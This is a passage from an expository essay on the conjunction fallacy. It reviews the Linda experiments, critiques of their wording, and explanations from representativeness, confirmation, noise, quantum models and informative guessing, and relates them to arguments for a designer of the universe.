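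No student saw both statements, so no individual contradicted the rule. The average ranks also differed by only about a quarter of a place on a list of four, and ranks don't show what probabilities the students had in mind. The comparison with drug addiction is more striking, though it is also between groups. But an indirect test is closer to how people encounter such claims outside a laboratory. A juror hears the prosecutor's story with the motive included and isn't asked to rate the same story without it. Tversky and Kahneman remark that a lawyer who fills in guesses about a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although each guess can only lower its probability.

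In other problems of this type, they found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and does not come to mind as soon as someone mentions the act. Silencing a witness meets all three conditions. The sketch presents Mr P. as a smuggler with something to hide, but "he killed one of his employees" does not immediately bring that motive to mind.

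"Someone set up the universe" and "someone set up the universe so that there would be living beings" stand in the same relation as the two statements about Mr P. The second adds a purpose to the first, so it can't be more probable, but the experiment gives us reason to expect that many people will find it easier to believe. However, the students knew a good deal about Mr P. that made his motive plausible, and we know nothing comparable about a generic designer. Also, a person who grew up with the idea that God wanted creatures to exist will probably think of that purpose without a reminder. The third condition then fails, and the added words may make little difference. A claim about a designer may feel more probable once someone supplies a purpose, and the experiment shows that this feeling is a poor guide. It can't show that the claim is false or even improbable.

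### Counting men in a survey

Tversky and Kahneman reduced the error most when they returned to heart attacks and asked for numbers. They told 147 students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked them to estimate what percentage of the men had had at least one heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had at least one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students.

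These students may have answered a different question, which is what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. To test this, the researchers put that question to another 55 students, whose average answer was 59%. The students who had broken the rule gave an average of only 45% for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. So they weren't all confusing "and" with "given", though some of them may have been.

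Two small changes to the question had a large effect. The first was to ask for the percentage of men over 55 before asking for the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second was to say that the survey covered 100 men and ask how many fell into each group.

| Form of the question | Students | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with the men over 55 estimated first | 159 | 31% |
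| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with the men over 55 estimated first | 360 | 11% |

Someone who thinks of 100 men can picture the older heart patients as a smaller group within the heart patients. "Bank teller" and "feminist" describe one woman, so readers have no group to picture unless the question supplies one. This may also be why a similar change made little difference for the obstetricians, who were estimating the chances of a single patient. When Arkes and colleagues had a new group estimate the two steps of the delivery first, 70% still went wrong, compared with 75% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

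Asking for numbers helps less when each person sees only one of the two claims. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to guess how many seven-letter words of a given form appear in four pages of a novel. The median guess was 13.4 for words ending in "-ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used a much larger sample of 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, with each group judging one description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". They also described James, a talented dropout from a bohemian family who travelled to Asia to learn crafts. The averages were 18.4 for "Republicans"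 and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists", the order the conjunction rule requires.

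## Whether the Linda answers are mistakes

Ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" breaks the conjunction rule only if the person took "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers and "probable" to mean mathematically probable. The psychologist Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, argued that many participants did not understand the wording as Tversky and Kahneman intended, and that their answers were sensible given how they understood it. If he is right, the experiments are poor evidence that people overrate detailed claims, including claims about a designer.

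### "Bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist"

Someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, just as customers who see "soup" and "soup with bread" on a menu expect the plain soup to come without bread. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by proposing that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be relevant and informative. The sketch of Linda, which mentions demonstrations and her concern for social justice, helps a great deal in deciding which of these two kinds of bank teller she would be, but it is no help in choosing between the statements if one includes the other.

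On this reading, the two claims cannot both be true, and the conjunction rule does not determine which is more probable. Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and, if she is one, an 80% chance of being a feminist. Then the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%, and the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist is 1%. A person who compared these two possibilities and chose the feminist bank teller would be right.

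Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, reviewed estimates of the share of people who read the statement this way, which ranged from 20% to 50%. In one of the experiments they cover, Dulany and Hilton gave 61 people the Linda problem and then asked which of four readings of "Linda is a bank teller" came closest to their own. Thirty-two of the 61 had broken the rule, but only 16 of those had read the statement as leaving open whether Linda was a feminist. Counting only these 16 as mistaken lowers the error rate from 52% to 26%. Some of the other 16 may have simply made the error and then chosen a reading that excused it.

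Changing the wording of the statement avoids that problem, but the results vary between studies. When Messer and Griggs added "regardless of whether or not she is also active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell from 77% to 56%. A similar change by Macdonald and Gilhooly lowered it from 75% to 21%. Morier and Borgida instead listed "bank teller who is not a feminist" as a separate option, so that nobody had a reason to read "not a feminist" into the plain statement. The error rate hardly changed for Linda, from 80% to 77%, but it fell from 77% to 49% for Bill, a man described as lifeless who might be an accountant who plays jazz. Agnoli and Krantz found no support for the idea that this reading explains the errors. Some people do read the statement this way, and this accounts for some of the errors, but the share depends so much on the exact wording that no single figure is very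 informative.

People can make the same substitution about a designer. Someone who finds "God set up the universe so that there would be living beings" more probable than "someone set up the universe" may actually have compared it with "someone set up the universe without caring about living beings". Those two claims can't both be true, and the one about a purposeful designer may well be more probable. The mistake would be to conclude that a purposeful designer is more probable than a designer of any kind.

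### What people mean by "probable"

Gigerenzer points out that the Oxford English Dictionary gives "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth" among the senses of "probable". A detailed story can be more plausible than a bare one. He and Hertwig argue that people who read about Linda have good reason to read the word this way, because a mathematical sense would make the description of her irrelevant.

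To find out how people understood the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave it to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the rule. Each student then explained the task to an imaginary participant who spoke limited German and did not know the word for "probability". The students produced 39 paraphrases, of which only 7 had a mathematical meaning. Twelve of the 15 who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

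This is good evidence that most of the students weren't thinking of percentages, but it is weaker as an excuse for their answers. Of the 32 non-mathematical paraphrases, 13 were "possibility", the most common, or "conceivability". Linda can't be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller, so if the first is possible, the second is too. Someone who ranked the statements by possibility would still have put them in the wrong order. "Correspondence", which came up six times, is a better excuse, since Linda does correspond more closely to a feminist bank teller than to a bank teller.

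In a second experiment, with 90 students in Salzburg, some of the students first rated how well Linda matched their idea of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that these students would not expect to answer the same question twice, and would therefore take "probable" to mean something other than "typical". Of the students who rated her first, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who did not. Among students who had to think aloud, the rates were 27% for those who rated her first and 82% for those who did not.

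Some students who obeyed the conjunction rule did so for a bad reason. Sixteen of the students who thought aloud after the rating ranked "feminist bank teller" last. Five of them mentioned that the class of bank tellers includes the feminist ones, and seven thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

Asking for numbers had the largest effect. Twenty students in Munich estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both, and none of them broke the conjunction rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then tested several versions in Salzburg, with about 24 students per version. The first row of the table comes from the experiment with the ratings.

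| Question | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rank the statements about Linda by probability | 88% |
| Estimate the probabilities for Linda, picked by chance from 200 similar women | 67% |
| Estimate how many of 200 similar women fit each statement | 13% |
| The same, after a sketch of Linda alone | 20% |
| The same, after a sketch of Linda alone, with no total given | 16% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought numbers helped only by making readers picture a definite group. If so, the 200 women in the second row should have helped more, and removing the total in the last row should have brought the errors back. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that "how many" helps mainly because it has fewer meanings than "probable". But anyone who estimates how many women are bank tellers is also thinking of a group, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

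Tversky and Kahneman's dice bet did not use the word "probable", and most students still chose the longer sequence. Macdonald again offered a charitable reading, that the students may have thought they were betting on the number of red and green faces, in any order. The longer option would then have been the best choice, with a probability of about 8% against 4% for the shorter one. This is hard to believe, because the instructions said that students would win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared on successive rolls.

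### Probabilities for a single woman

For a strict frequentist, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that have a given feature, and Linda is a single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. If he is right, the probability that Linda is a bank teller has no meaning either, and nobody can break the laws of probability by ranking it, whatever participants had in mind. Gigerenzer objects to experimenters who impose on their participants the view that single cases have probabilities. He quotes Karl Popper on his dismay at learning that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave hypotheses a mathematical probability.

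Kahneman and Tversky argued in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), the paper to which Gigerenzer was replying, that we can compare probabilities without giving them numbers. Whatever we think of the probability that a particular patient will die, the patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and most people would call the opposite claim false, not meaningless. Kahneman and Tversky also ask whether someone who gives a probability of 99% to both an event and its opposite has made a mistake.

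Gigerenzer answers that a sensible person might well say that a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week than within a year, because the person takes "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after this week. This is a good point about language, like the one about bank tellers, but it gives no reason to accept the ranking once everyone agrees that "within a year" includes the first week.

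Gigerenzer's view may also be milder than his opponents thought. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a philosophical paper, argues that he accepts some standards for judgments about single cases and objects only that psychologists took one particular standard for granted.

The strict frequentist view would also stop both believers and sceptics from using Bayes' theorem to argue about a designer. Even so, "a good designer set up the universe" can't be true unless "a designer set up the universe" is true, whether or not either claim has a probability.

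### The rest of the 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer had argued that the error largely disappears when people estimate numbers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that it disappears when the same person sees both classes together and can adjust one estimate to fit the other. To test this, they asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda belonged to various classes. Of the 36 students who estimated both "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists", 64% obeyed the rule. Another 33 estimated "bank tellers" and high school teachers, and their median answer for bank tellers was in the range 13 to 20. The other 31 saw "bank tellers and active feminists" instead of "bank tellers", and their median answer for that class was "more than 50".

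This is the best evidence for Kahneman and Tversky's view. "How many" can't mean "how plausible", and students who never saw the two classes side by side had no reason to think "bank tellers" excluded the feminists. Gigerenzer replied that the result does not violate consistency, because no student gave both estimates. Kahneman and Tversky had compared this argument to saying that a trial can't show that one drug is better than another because no patient took both.

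Gigerenzer's criticism of the explanation is stronger. Kahneman and Tversky hold that people judge by representativeness, roughly how well a case fits a type, but they did not specify when people do this. If people neglect base rates, a psychologist can attribute this to representativeness. If people rely on base rates too much, the psychologist can attribute this to anchoring, the habit of staying close to a starting figure. The theory therefore doesn't predict which result will occur. Kahneman and Tversky answered that much good psychology leaves such conditions open, and that their results "require explanation" whether or not anyone calls them errors.

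### A test designed by both sides

The word "and" was ambiguous in the experiment with 1,000 women. A museum that offers free entry to "students and pensioners" doesn't require visitors to be both. If a student took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone who is one or the other, a higher estimate is correct, because that group includes all the bank tellers and more. Gigerenzer estimates that another 10% to 20% of people interpret the original statement as the conditional "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist." The conjunction rule doesn't apply to the probability of that conditional.

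Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested the loophole in what they call an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the experiments with the help of an arbiter, in this case Mellers. The three believed the method was new until Edwin Locke told them he had taken part in a similar collaboration, according to the journal's *Erratum* (2001).

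Hertwig proposed two phrases that allow only the narrow reading, "bank tellers who are feminists" and "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman agreed that "who are" would remove the effect but expected it to persist with "and are". When the list contained filler items, unrelated statements that disguise the comparison, the effect persisted with every phrase, even though participants were asked for numbers. When the experimenters removed the fillers, the effect disappeared with both of Hertwig's phrases. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently. But fillers don't change the meaning of "who are", so the ambiguity of "and" can't be the whole explanation.

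Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of this work in a preregistered study in 2021. They tested both the "bank tellers and feminists" wording and the "and are" wording, and found no evidence that the ambiguity of "and" produces the effect for Linda. They did not test "who are", the phrase that both Hertwig and Kahneman had expected to work. For James, the bohemian dropout, they found no effect with either wording, so a sketch that makes a detail fitting is not always enough to raise people's estimates.

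Tentori, Bonini and Osherson directly checked how people understand "and" in problems like Linda's, once with probabilities and once with numbers. In both versions, most participants understood "and" as requiring both conditions, but the error was still common among those who did.

### What separate groups can show

The largest recent result comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of answers from 2,058 American adults. Everyone read the sketch of Linda and judged how probable it was that she taught in an elementary school, and that she worked in a bookstore and took yoga classes. One group then judged "a bank teller" and the other "a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The scale ran from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable).

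| | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| First time | 2.43 | 3.38 |
| About three weeks later | 2.52 | 3.35 |

The first group's average lies between "very improbable" and "somewhat probable", and the second group's between "somewhat probable" and "moderately probable". With this many people, chance can't explain a gap of almost a full point. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups should have had much the same beliefs about Linda. If everyone had based their ratings on the same consistent set of probabilities and used the scale in the same way, the second average could not have been higher than the first.

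The second condition matters because people adjust a scale of words to whatever they are judging. A person can call one mouse large and one elephant small without thinking that the mouse is larger. Hertwig and Gigerenzer raise this worry about comparing separate groups in general, citing earlier work by Birnbaum and Mellers. Someone who reads only "bank teller" may compare Linda with typical bank tellers, while someone who reads "feminist bank teller" may compare her with typical feminists. Repeating the question three weeks later doesn't remove this problem, because each person saw the same version again and could adjust the scale in the same way.

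Estimates of numbers are less open to the objection, because 50 women out of 1,000 is more than 20 whatever one compares Linda with. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves found the effect with numbers when they repeated Tversky and Kahneman's question about seven-letter words in a novel. One group's median estimate was that 300 of 2,000 words would end in "-ing". Another group's was that 50 would have "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" does. When a third group estimated both, the medians were 150 and 250, and only 26% broke the rule. The gap between the first two groups can't come from how people read "probable", "and" or "bank teller", because the question contains none of those words.

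A result like this doesn't show how many people would break the rule if they saw both claims, and the word estimates show that most may not. It also doesn't show which of the two judgments needs correcting. The people who rated "feminist bank teller" may have rated it too high, or those who rated "bank teller" may have rated it too low because that phrase alone gave them no reason to think of the kind of bank teller Linda might be.

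This last possibility matters for arguments for a designer. Suppose someone gives 10% to "some agent set up the universe" and, on another occasion, 30% to "God set up the universe because he wanted there to be creatures". These figures violate the conjunction rule, but the person can fix them by lowering the second to 10%, raising the first to 30%, or settling on something in between. Which change is reasonable depends only on the evidence and the priors.

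### How much is left

The charitable readings account for much of the original error rate. If half of those who preferred "feminist bank teller" in 1983 had excluded the feminists from "bank teller", as in Dulany and Hilton's sample, the rate of 85% for the two-statement version would fall to a little over 40%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 32 people. When the same person estimates numbers for both claims, the error rates for Linda in Hertwig and Gigerenzer and in Kahneman and Tversky range from zero to 36%. Many people who seemed not to grasp the conjunction rule can follow it when the question is clear, but a minority still break it.

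The readings do much less to explain why people who see only the detailed claim give it a higher figure than other people give the plain one. For Linda, this result has now appeared with numerical answers, with a less ambiguous "and", and in a sample of two thousand. The people in these experiments judged a fitting detail about a woman they had just read about, not about a designer, and the failure with James is a reason not to assume that every fitting detail has the same effect.

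## Why a more detailed claim can feel more probable

Misunderstood wording explains only some conjunction errors, so psychologists have proposed mental processes that could explain the rest. The proposals differ on which added details should mislead people, and experiments can test this. The answer matters for claims about a designer because believers add some details that fit the evidence very well and others that have little to do with it.

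### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller by how much she resembles a typical one. Kahneman (2018), in the online text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, calls this attribute substitution. The question about probability is hard, the answer to a related question comes to mind at once, and people give that answer without noticing the switch. He compares this to viewing a picture of two horses that are the same size on the page. Depth in the picture makes one horse look bigger, and viewers who try to report its size on the page instead report the size of the animal in the scene.

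Resemblance doesn't obey the conjunction rule. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is the sum of the probabilities that she is each kind of bank teller, including kinds that don't fit her description. Resemblance works more like an average. Narrowing "bank tellers" to the feminist ones removes many women who are unlike Linda, which raises the average resemblance but lowers the total probability.

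The substitution would explain why the students who ranked the statements about Linda by resemblance in 1983 produced almost the same order as those who ranked them by probability. Kahneman adds that 85% of those who judged resemblance put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", which is a sensible order for resemblance.

### Engineers, lawyers and Tom W.

The same habit should make people neglect base rates, since the number of people in a profession makes no difference to what a typical member is like. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested this with 171 people. They told one group that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other group 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer.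 One description was of Jack, a careful man of 45 with no interest in politics, whose hobbies include carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

Bayes' theorem determines how much the two groups' answers should differ, even though nobody knows how strongly carpentry suggests that someone is an engineer. The likelihood ratio for Jack's description is the same in both groups, so only the prior odds differ, at 30 to 70 in the first and 70 to 30 in the second. The posterior odds in the second group should therefore be (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, times those in the first. If the right answer in the first group is 50%, the right answer in the second is about 84%.

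| | Group with 30 engineers | Group with 70 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five descriptions | 50% | 55% |
| Dick, whose description fits both professions | 50% | 50% |
| A man with no description | 30% | 70% |

The group sizes had a small effect on the averages, much smaller than the theorem requires. The last two rows are more revealing, because people used the base rate correctly when they had no description but ignored it when they read Dick's. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that description, of an able and well-liked married man of 30, to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%. Instead both groups said 50%, as if evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well made them equally probable.

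In another experiment in the paper, 114 graduate students in psychology read about Tom W., an orderly and rather unsociable student with a taste for corny puns. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. A separate group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The description came from a personality test that Tom had supposedly taken in his last year at school, and the psychology students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time.

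In a further study, one group learned that students who made such predictions from the descriptions were right in about 55% of cases, and another that they were right in 27%. The second group's average confidence was lower, at 56% against 70%, but it preferred the same answers, and its rankings were no closer to the base rates.

Kahneman thinks people can overcome the habit. He cites work by Nisbett and colleagues in which people reasoned statistically most often about games of chance, sometimes about sport, and rarely about the psychology of individuals. Brief training in the logic of sets also improved performance on a simple version of the Linda problem. On his account, people override their first answer if a rule they accept comes to mind early enough. A designer's character and aims are more like the psychology of an individual than like dice, so people are least likely to think of the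 rule on this sort of subject.

Representativeness is a weaker explanation for errors in problems that give no description of a person to match. The health survey problem includes no personality sketch of Mr F., and Tversky and Kahneman attribute the errors about him to the causal link between age and heart attacks, which is reasonable but adds a second explanation. Tentori and Crupi (2009), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, count forecasts and medical prognoses among the cases that representativeness explains poorly, and they have proposed a single account to cover them all.

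### Strong support and low probability

Tentori and Crupi think that people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim when the question is how probable the claim is. Support here means confirmation, the amount by which evidence raises a claim's probability. Two simple ways of measuring it are

difference measure: P(H | E) − P(H)

ratio measure: P(H | E) / P(H)

A positive difference, or a ratio above 1, means that the evidence supports the claim. The two measures can give different answers about which of two claims has more support. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% has a larger ratio than a rise from 50% to 70%, but a smaller difference.

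Suppose a city has 10,000 women of Linda's age. Of these, 400 are bank tellers, and 80 of the bank tellers are feminists. The sketch of Linda fits 500 of the 10,000 women. Sixteen of the 500 are bank tellers, and 12 of those are feminists.

| | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the sketch | 4% | 0.8% |
| Probability after the sketch | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Difference | −0.8 points | +1.6 points |
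| Ratio | 0.8 | 3 |

The sketch triples the probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller and slightly lowers the probability that she is a bank teller. Anyone who ranks the two claims by how much the sketch supports them will correctly put the conjunction first. But the conjunction is still less probable, at 2.4% against 3.2%.

The probability of a conjunction is a product, so the ratio of 3 is also a product: 0.8 for "bank teller" times 3.75 for "feminist, given bank teller". The second factor is 3.75 because the sketch raises the share of feminists among bank tellers from 20% to 75%. On the ratio measure, then, an added detail increases the support whenever the evidence makes that detail more probable among the cases in which the plain claim is true. The difference measure gives the same result here, because the sketch lowers the probability of a non-feminist bank teller from 3.2% to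 0.8%, and that drop reduces the probability of the plain claim but not of the conjunction.

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, proved that the result does not depend on the choice of confirmation measure in cases like Linda's, where the evidence does not support the plain claim but does support the added detail once the plain claim is assumed. Their account also makes representativeness more precise. Tenenbaum and Griffiths had earlier proposed measuring how representative evidence is of a hypothesis by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the hypothesis and its denial, which is a standard measure of confirmation.

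People seem to be better at judging support than probability. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers first asked 200 students at University College London whether they could ski, liked cigars, had a driving licence and so on. From the answers, the researchers could calculate, for example, how probable it was that a male student liked cigars, and how much learning that a student was male supported the claim that the student liked cigars. Other students from the same university then judged both probability and support in 56 such cases, twice, seven to ten days apart. Their judgments of support were more accurate than their judgments of probability and more consistent between the two sessions. The judgments of support also predicted the direction of the errors in the judgments of probability.

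### The violinist's umbrella

In the Linda problem, the sketch strongly supports the detail "feminist", which is also very probable, so the problem can't show whether the support or the probability produces the error. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated the two in the four studies of *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013). In one study, participants learned that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three claims: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

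Nearly everybody owns an umbrella, so most participants rated owning one as more probable than giving music lessons. But a violin degree is evidence that someone gives music lessons and hardly evidence that they own an umbrella. Of the participants who broke the conjunction rule, 83% chose the mountaineer who gives music lessons and 17% chose the one who owns an umbrella. The result was similar when participants read no description and the only evidence was the plain claim itself. When the options were "M. is Swiss", "M. is Swiss and can ski" and "M. is Swiss and has a driving license", 79% of those who erred chose the skier, although participants thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a driving license than to be able to ski.

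These percentages are shares of the mistaken answers, so they don't show how often people made a mistake. But they are strong evidence against the idea that people average the probabilities of the two parts instead of multiplying them. An average would rise with the probability of the detail, so more of the errors should have involved the umbrella than the music lessons.

Other results are less favourable to the confirmation account. In a separate series of three experiments, people often broke the conjunction rule in cases that don't meet Crupi and colleagues' conditions, and tended not to break it in some cases that do. Defenders of the account replied that these results, properly understood, do not refute it, and presented new data.

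Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, gave 80 students and staff at an English university five problems, including those of Linda and the violinist. Between 33% and 44% of the answers to each problem broke the rule. In the three problems with a description, people who thought the evidence counted against the plain claim were more likely to make the error, as the account predicts. But people who thought the evidence supported the detail more strongly were not significantly more likely to make it. This second result is a real difficulty for the account, but the study is a different test from the one with the umbrella. On average, the participants thought every detail had substantial support, so the study mainly compares strong support with stronger support, whereas the umbrella has almost none. Perhaps a detail needs some support to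 mislead people, and beyond a certain point more support makes no difference, although Fisk and colleagues looked for such a threshold and found no sign of one.

Music lessons are also more relevant than an umbrella to someone who has just read about a violin degree. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identifies this difference as a flaw in the 2013 studies. It reports two experiments in which making the added detail relevant to the conversation, without changing its probability or its support, raised the error rate. Some of the effect that Tentori and colleagues attribute to support may therefore come from relevance.

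If confirmation is even part of the explanation, it applies to the argument from fine-tuning. Physical constants that allow life are stronger evidence for a designer who wanted living beings than for a designer with unknown aims. A person can correctly notice this and then wrongly report that the more specific designer is more probable.

### Noise in the estimates

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts have proposed a much less interesting cause of the error, which is that people reason correctly but make random mistakes in counting. To estimate a probability, on this view, a person recalls or imagines a number of cases and counts how many fit the claim. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, assume that the person misreads each case with some small probability d. A case that fits is counted with probability 1 − d, and a case that doesn't fit slips in with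 probability d, so

average estimate of A = (1 − d) × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d.

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. If d is 10%, the 3.2% for "bank teller" in the city above becomes an average estimate of 12.6%, because most women are not bank tellers and the person miscounts a tenth of them as tellers. The 2.4% for "feminist bank teller" becomes 11.9%. The averages are still in the correct order, but the gap between them is smaller, at less than one point. Since single estimates vary around the average, many people will get the order wrong.

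To explain errors in more than half of the answers, Costello and Watts also suppose that people misread a conjunction slightly more often than a single claim, because it requires two checks. If the misreading rate for conjunctions is 12%, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" is 13.8%, which is above the 12.6% for "bank teller". The average estimates then break the conjunction rule, even though nobody has judged by resemblance or support.

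Each estimate includes its own miscounted cases, so the estimates for "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller but not a feminist" should add up to more than the estimate for "bank teller". With the figures above, the two parts add up to about 26%, while the whole is about 13%. Costello and colleagues found this kind of excess in people's estimates. It is hard to explain by resemblance alone, and it is good evidence that noise affects the estimates.

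Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, object that noise can't be the full explanation. Adding "owns an umbrella" barely lowers a claim's probability, so the true probabilities for the mountaineer with and without the umbrella are nearly equal, and noise should reverse their order more often than it does for the mountaineer with and without the music lessons. Participants instead reversed the order more often for the music lessons. Fisk and colleagues report that Costello and Watts have since shown that their model can produce the observed pattern under certain circumstances, and that it predicts error rates better than the confirmation account does.

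Crupi and Tentori also point out that the judgments would still be biased even if noise explained everything. Costello and colleagues call human judgment "surprisingly rational" because the underlying method is sound, but the resulting estimates are still too high for improbable claims, and somewhat more so for complicated ones. This bias could lead a person to feel that a very specific account of the designer has "at least a 10% chance".

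### When the order of the questions matters

Other researchers borrow the mathematics of quantum theory because they think its rules for combining probabilities describe judgment better than the usual ones. They don't claim that quantum physics goes on in the brain. The important feature of their approach is that answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next.

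In the simplest version, a person's beliefs about Linda are an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer is a line through the arrow's starting point. The probability of an answer is the square of the length of the arrow's shadow on that line. If the "bank teller" line is at 75 degrees to the arrow, its probability is about 7%. Suppose a "feminist" line lies between them, 25 degrees from the arrow and 50 degrees from the "bank teller" line. The probability of "feminist" is 82%. Starting from the "feminist" line, the probability of "bank teller" is 41%. Multiplying the two gives 34%, so reaching "bank teller" by way of "feminist" is about five times as probable as reaching it directly. Similarly, two polarising filters at right angles block light, but some gets through if a third filter is placed at a slant between them.

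Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, use a four-dimensional model and get similar figures, 7% for "bank teller" and 29% for the conjunction. They also reproduce the umbrella result. In their model, people can think about umbrellas and mountaineers together, so the ordinary rules of probability apply, but they have to think about music lessons and mountaineers one after the other.

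The model predicts that people who judge "feminist bank teller" first will often break the rule. People who have already judged "bank teller" start from that answer and can only go down, so they should make the error less often. Busemeyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and others in which the error appeared with the first order but not the second. They also derive an exact constraint on pairs of yes-or-no questions: the share of people who answer yes to one and no to the other must be the same whichever question comes first. Data from 70 national surveys fit this constraint.

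It is hard to decide which ideas people can hold in mind together. Busemeyer and colleagues concede that their account of the Linda problem is somewhat after the fact, because the theory did not predict whether people could hold feminism and bank telling in mind together. Costello and colleagues tested a case where the theory does make a prediction. If one event causes the other, people should make the error only about the effect, but participants in their experiments made it equally often about the cause.

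*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) removes much of the reason for preferring quantum rules. It proves that a model with ordinary probabilities can reproduce any data from a sequence of decisions, provided that each decision can change the person's mental state. The order effects are evidence that answering changes the state of mind, but they don't show that the change follows quantum rules.

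### A good guess says something

If a friend asks who broke the vase, "someone did" is the safest answer, but it is useless. "The child did" is more likely to be wrong, but most people would rather hear it. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman used the term "maxim of value" for the principle that a valuable answer is informative as well as probably true. By that standard, "feminist bank teller" could be a better answer than "bank teller" to the question "What do you think Linda is doing these days?"

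The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have developed the idea into a theory of guessing, on which people trade probability against informativeness when they settle on an answer. One way to score a guess is to multiply its probability by J raised to the power of s, where s is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out and J, which is at least 1, is the value the person places on being specific. Take the four combinations of bank teller or not and feminist or not. "Bank teller" rules out half of them, and "feminist bank teller" rules out three quarters. With the probabilities from the city, the scores are

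bank teller: 3.2% × J^0.5

feminist bank teller: 2.4% × J^0.75

The second is larger whenever J is above about 3.2. If J is 1, only probability counts and the conjunction can never score higher. On this account, people who rank the conjunction first are making a sensible guess, and their only mistake is offering it as a judgment of probability. The account also gives relevance a role, because mentioning an umbrella doesn't help answer the question that the description of a violinist brings to mind.

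Bets can test this explanation, because a winning bet pays the same however informative it is. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports that errors become less common when people bet real money, but that most participants still make them, even in a study that reminded people that "both events must happen for you to win the money on this bet". Informativeness may explain the errors that disappear when money is at stake. The remaining errors would have to come from a habit of guessing informatively that persists when it no longer pays, or from one of the other mechanisms.

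The roots of the error are still unclear, according to *The conjunction fallacy in perception* (Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger, 2026), which uses simple visual displays because stories leave so much room for interpretation. The proposed explanations are also less opposed than the debate suggests, since someone can both judge by support and miscount. The umbrella result is the best guide to which details mislead people. Details that seem related to the evidence mislead them much more than details that are merely probable.

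### Conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory is a detailed story about hidden agents and their purposes, so it is a natural place to look for conjunction errors outside the laboratory. The psychologists Robert Brotherton and Christopher French found that people who believe more strongly in conspiracy theories make more conjunction errors.

The correlation between conjunction errors and belief in conspiracy theories doesn't show that religious believers make more of these errors than other people, even though a designer is also a hidden agent with a purpose. Testing that would require separate data. The correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Breaking the rule might make conspiracy theories more attractive, or people who seldom check their first impressions might be prone to both.

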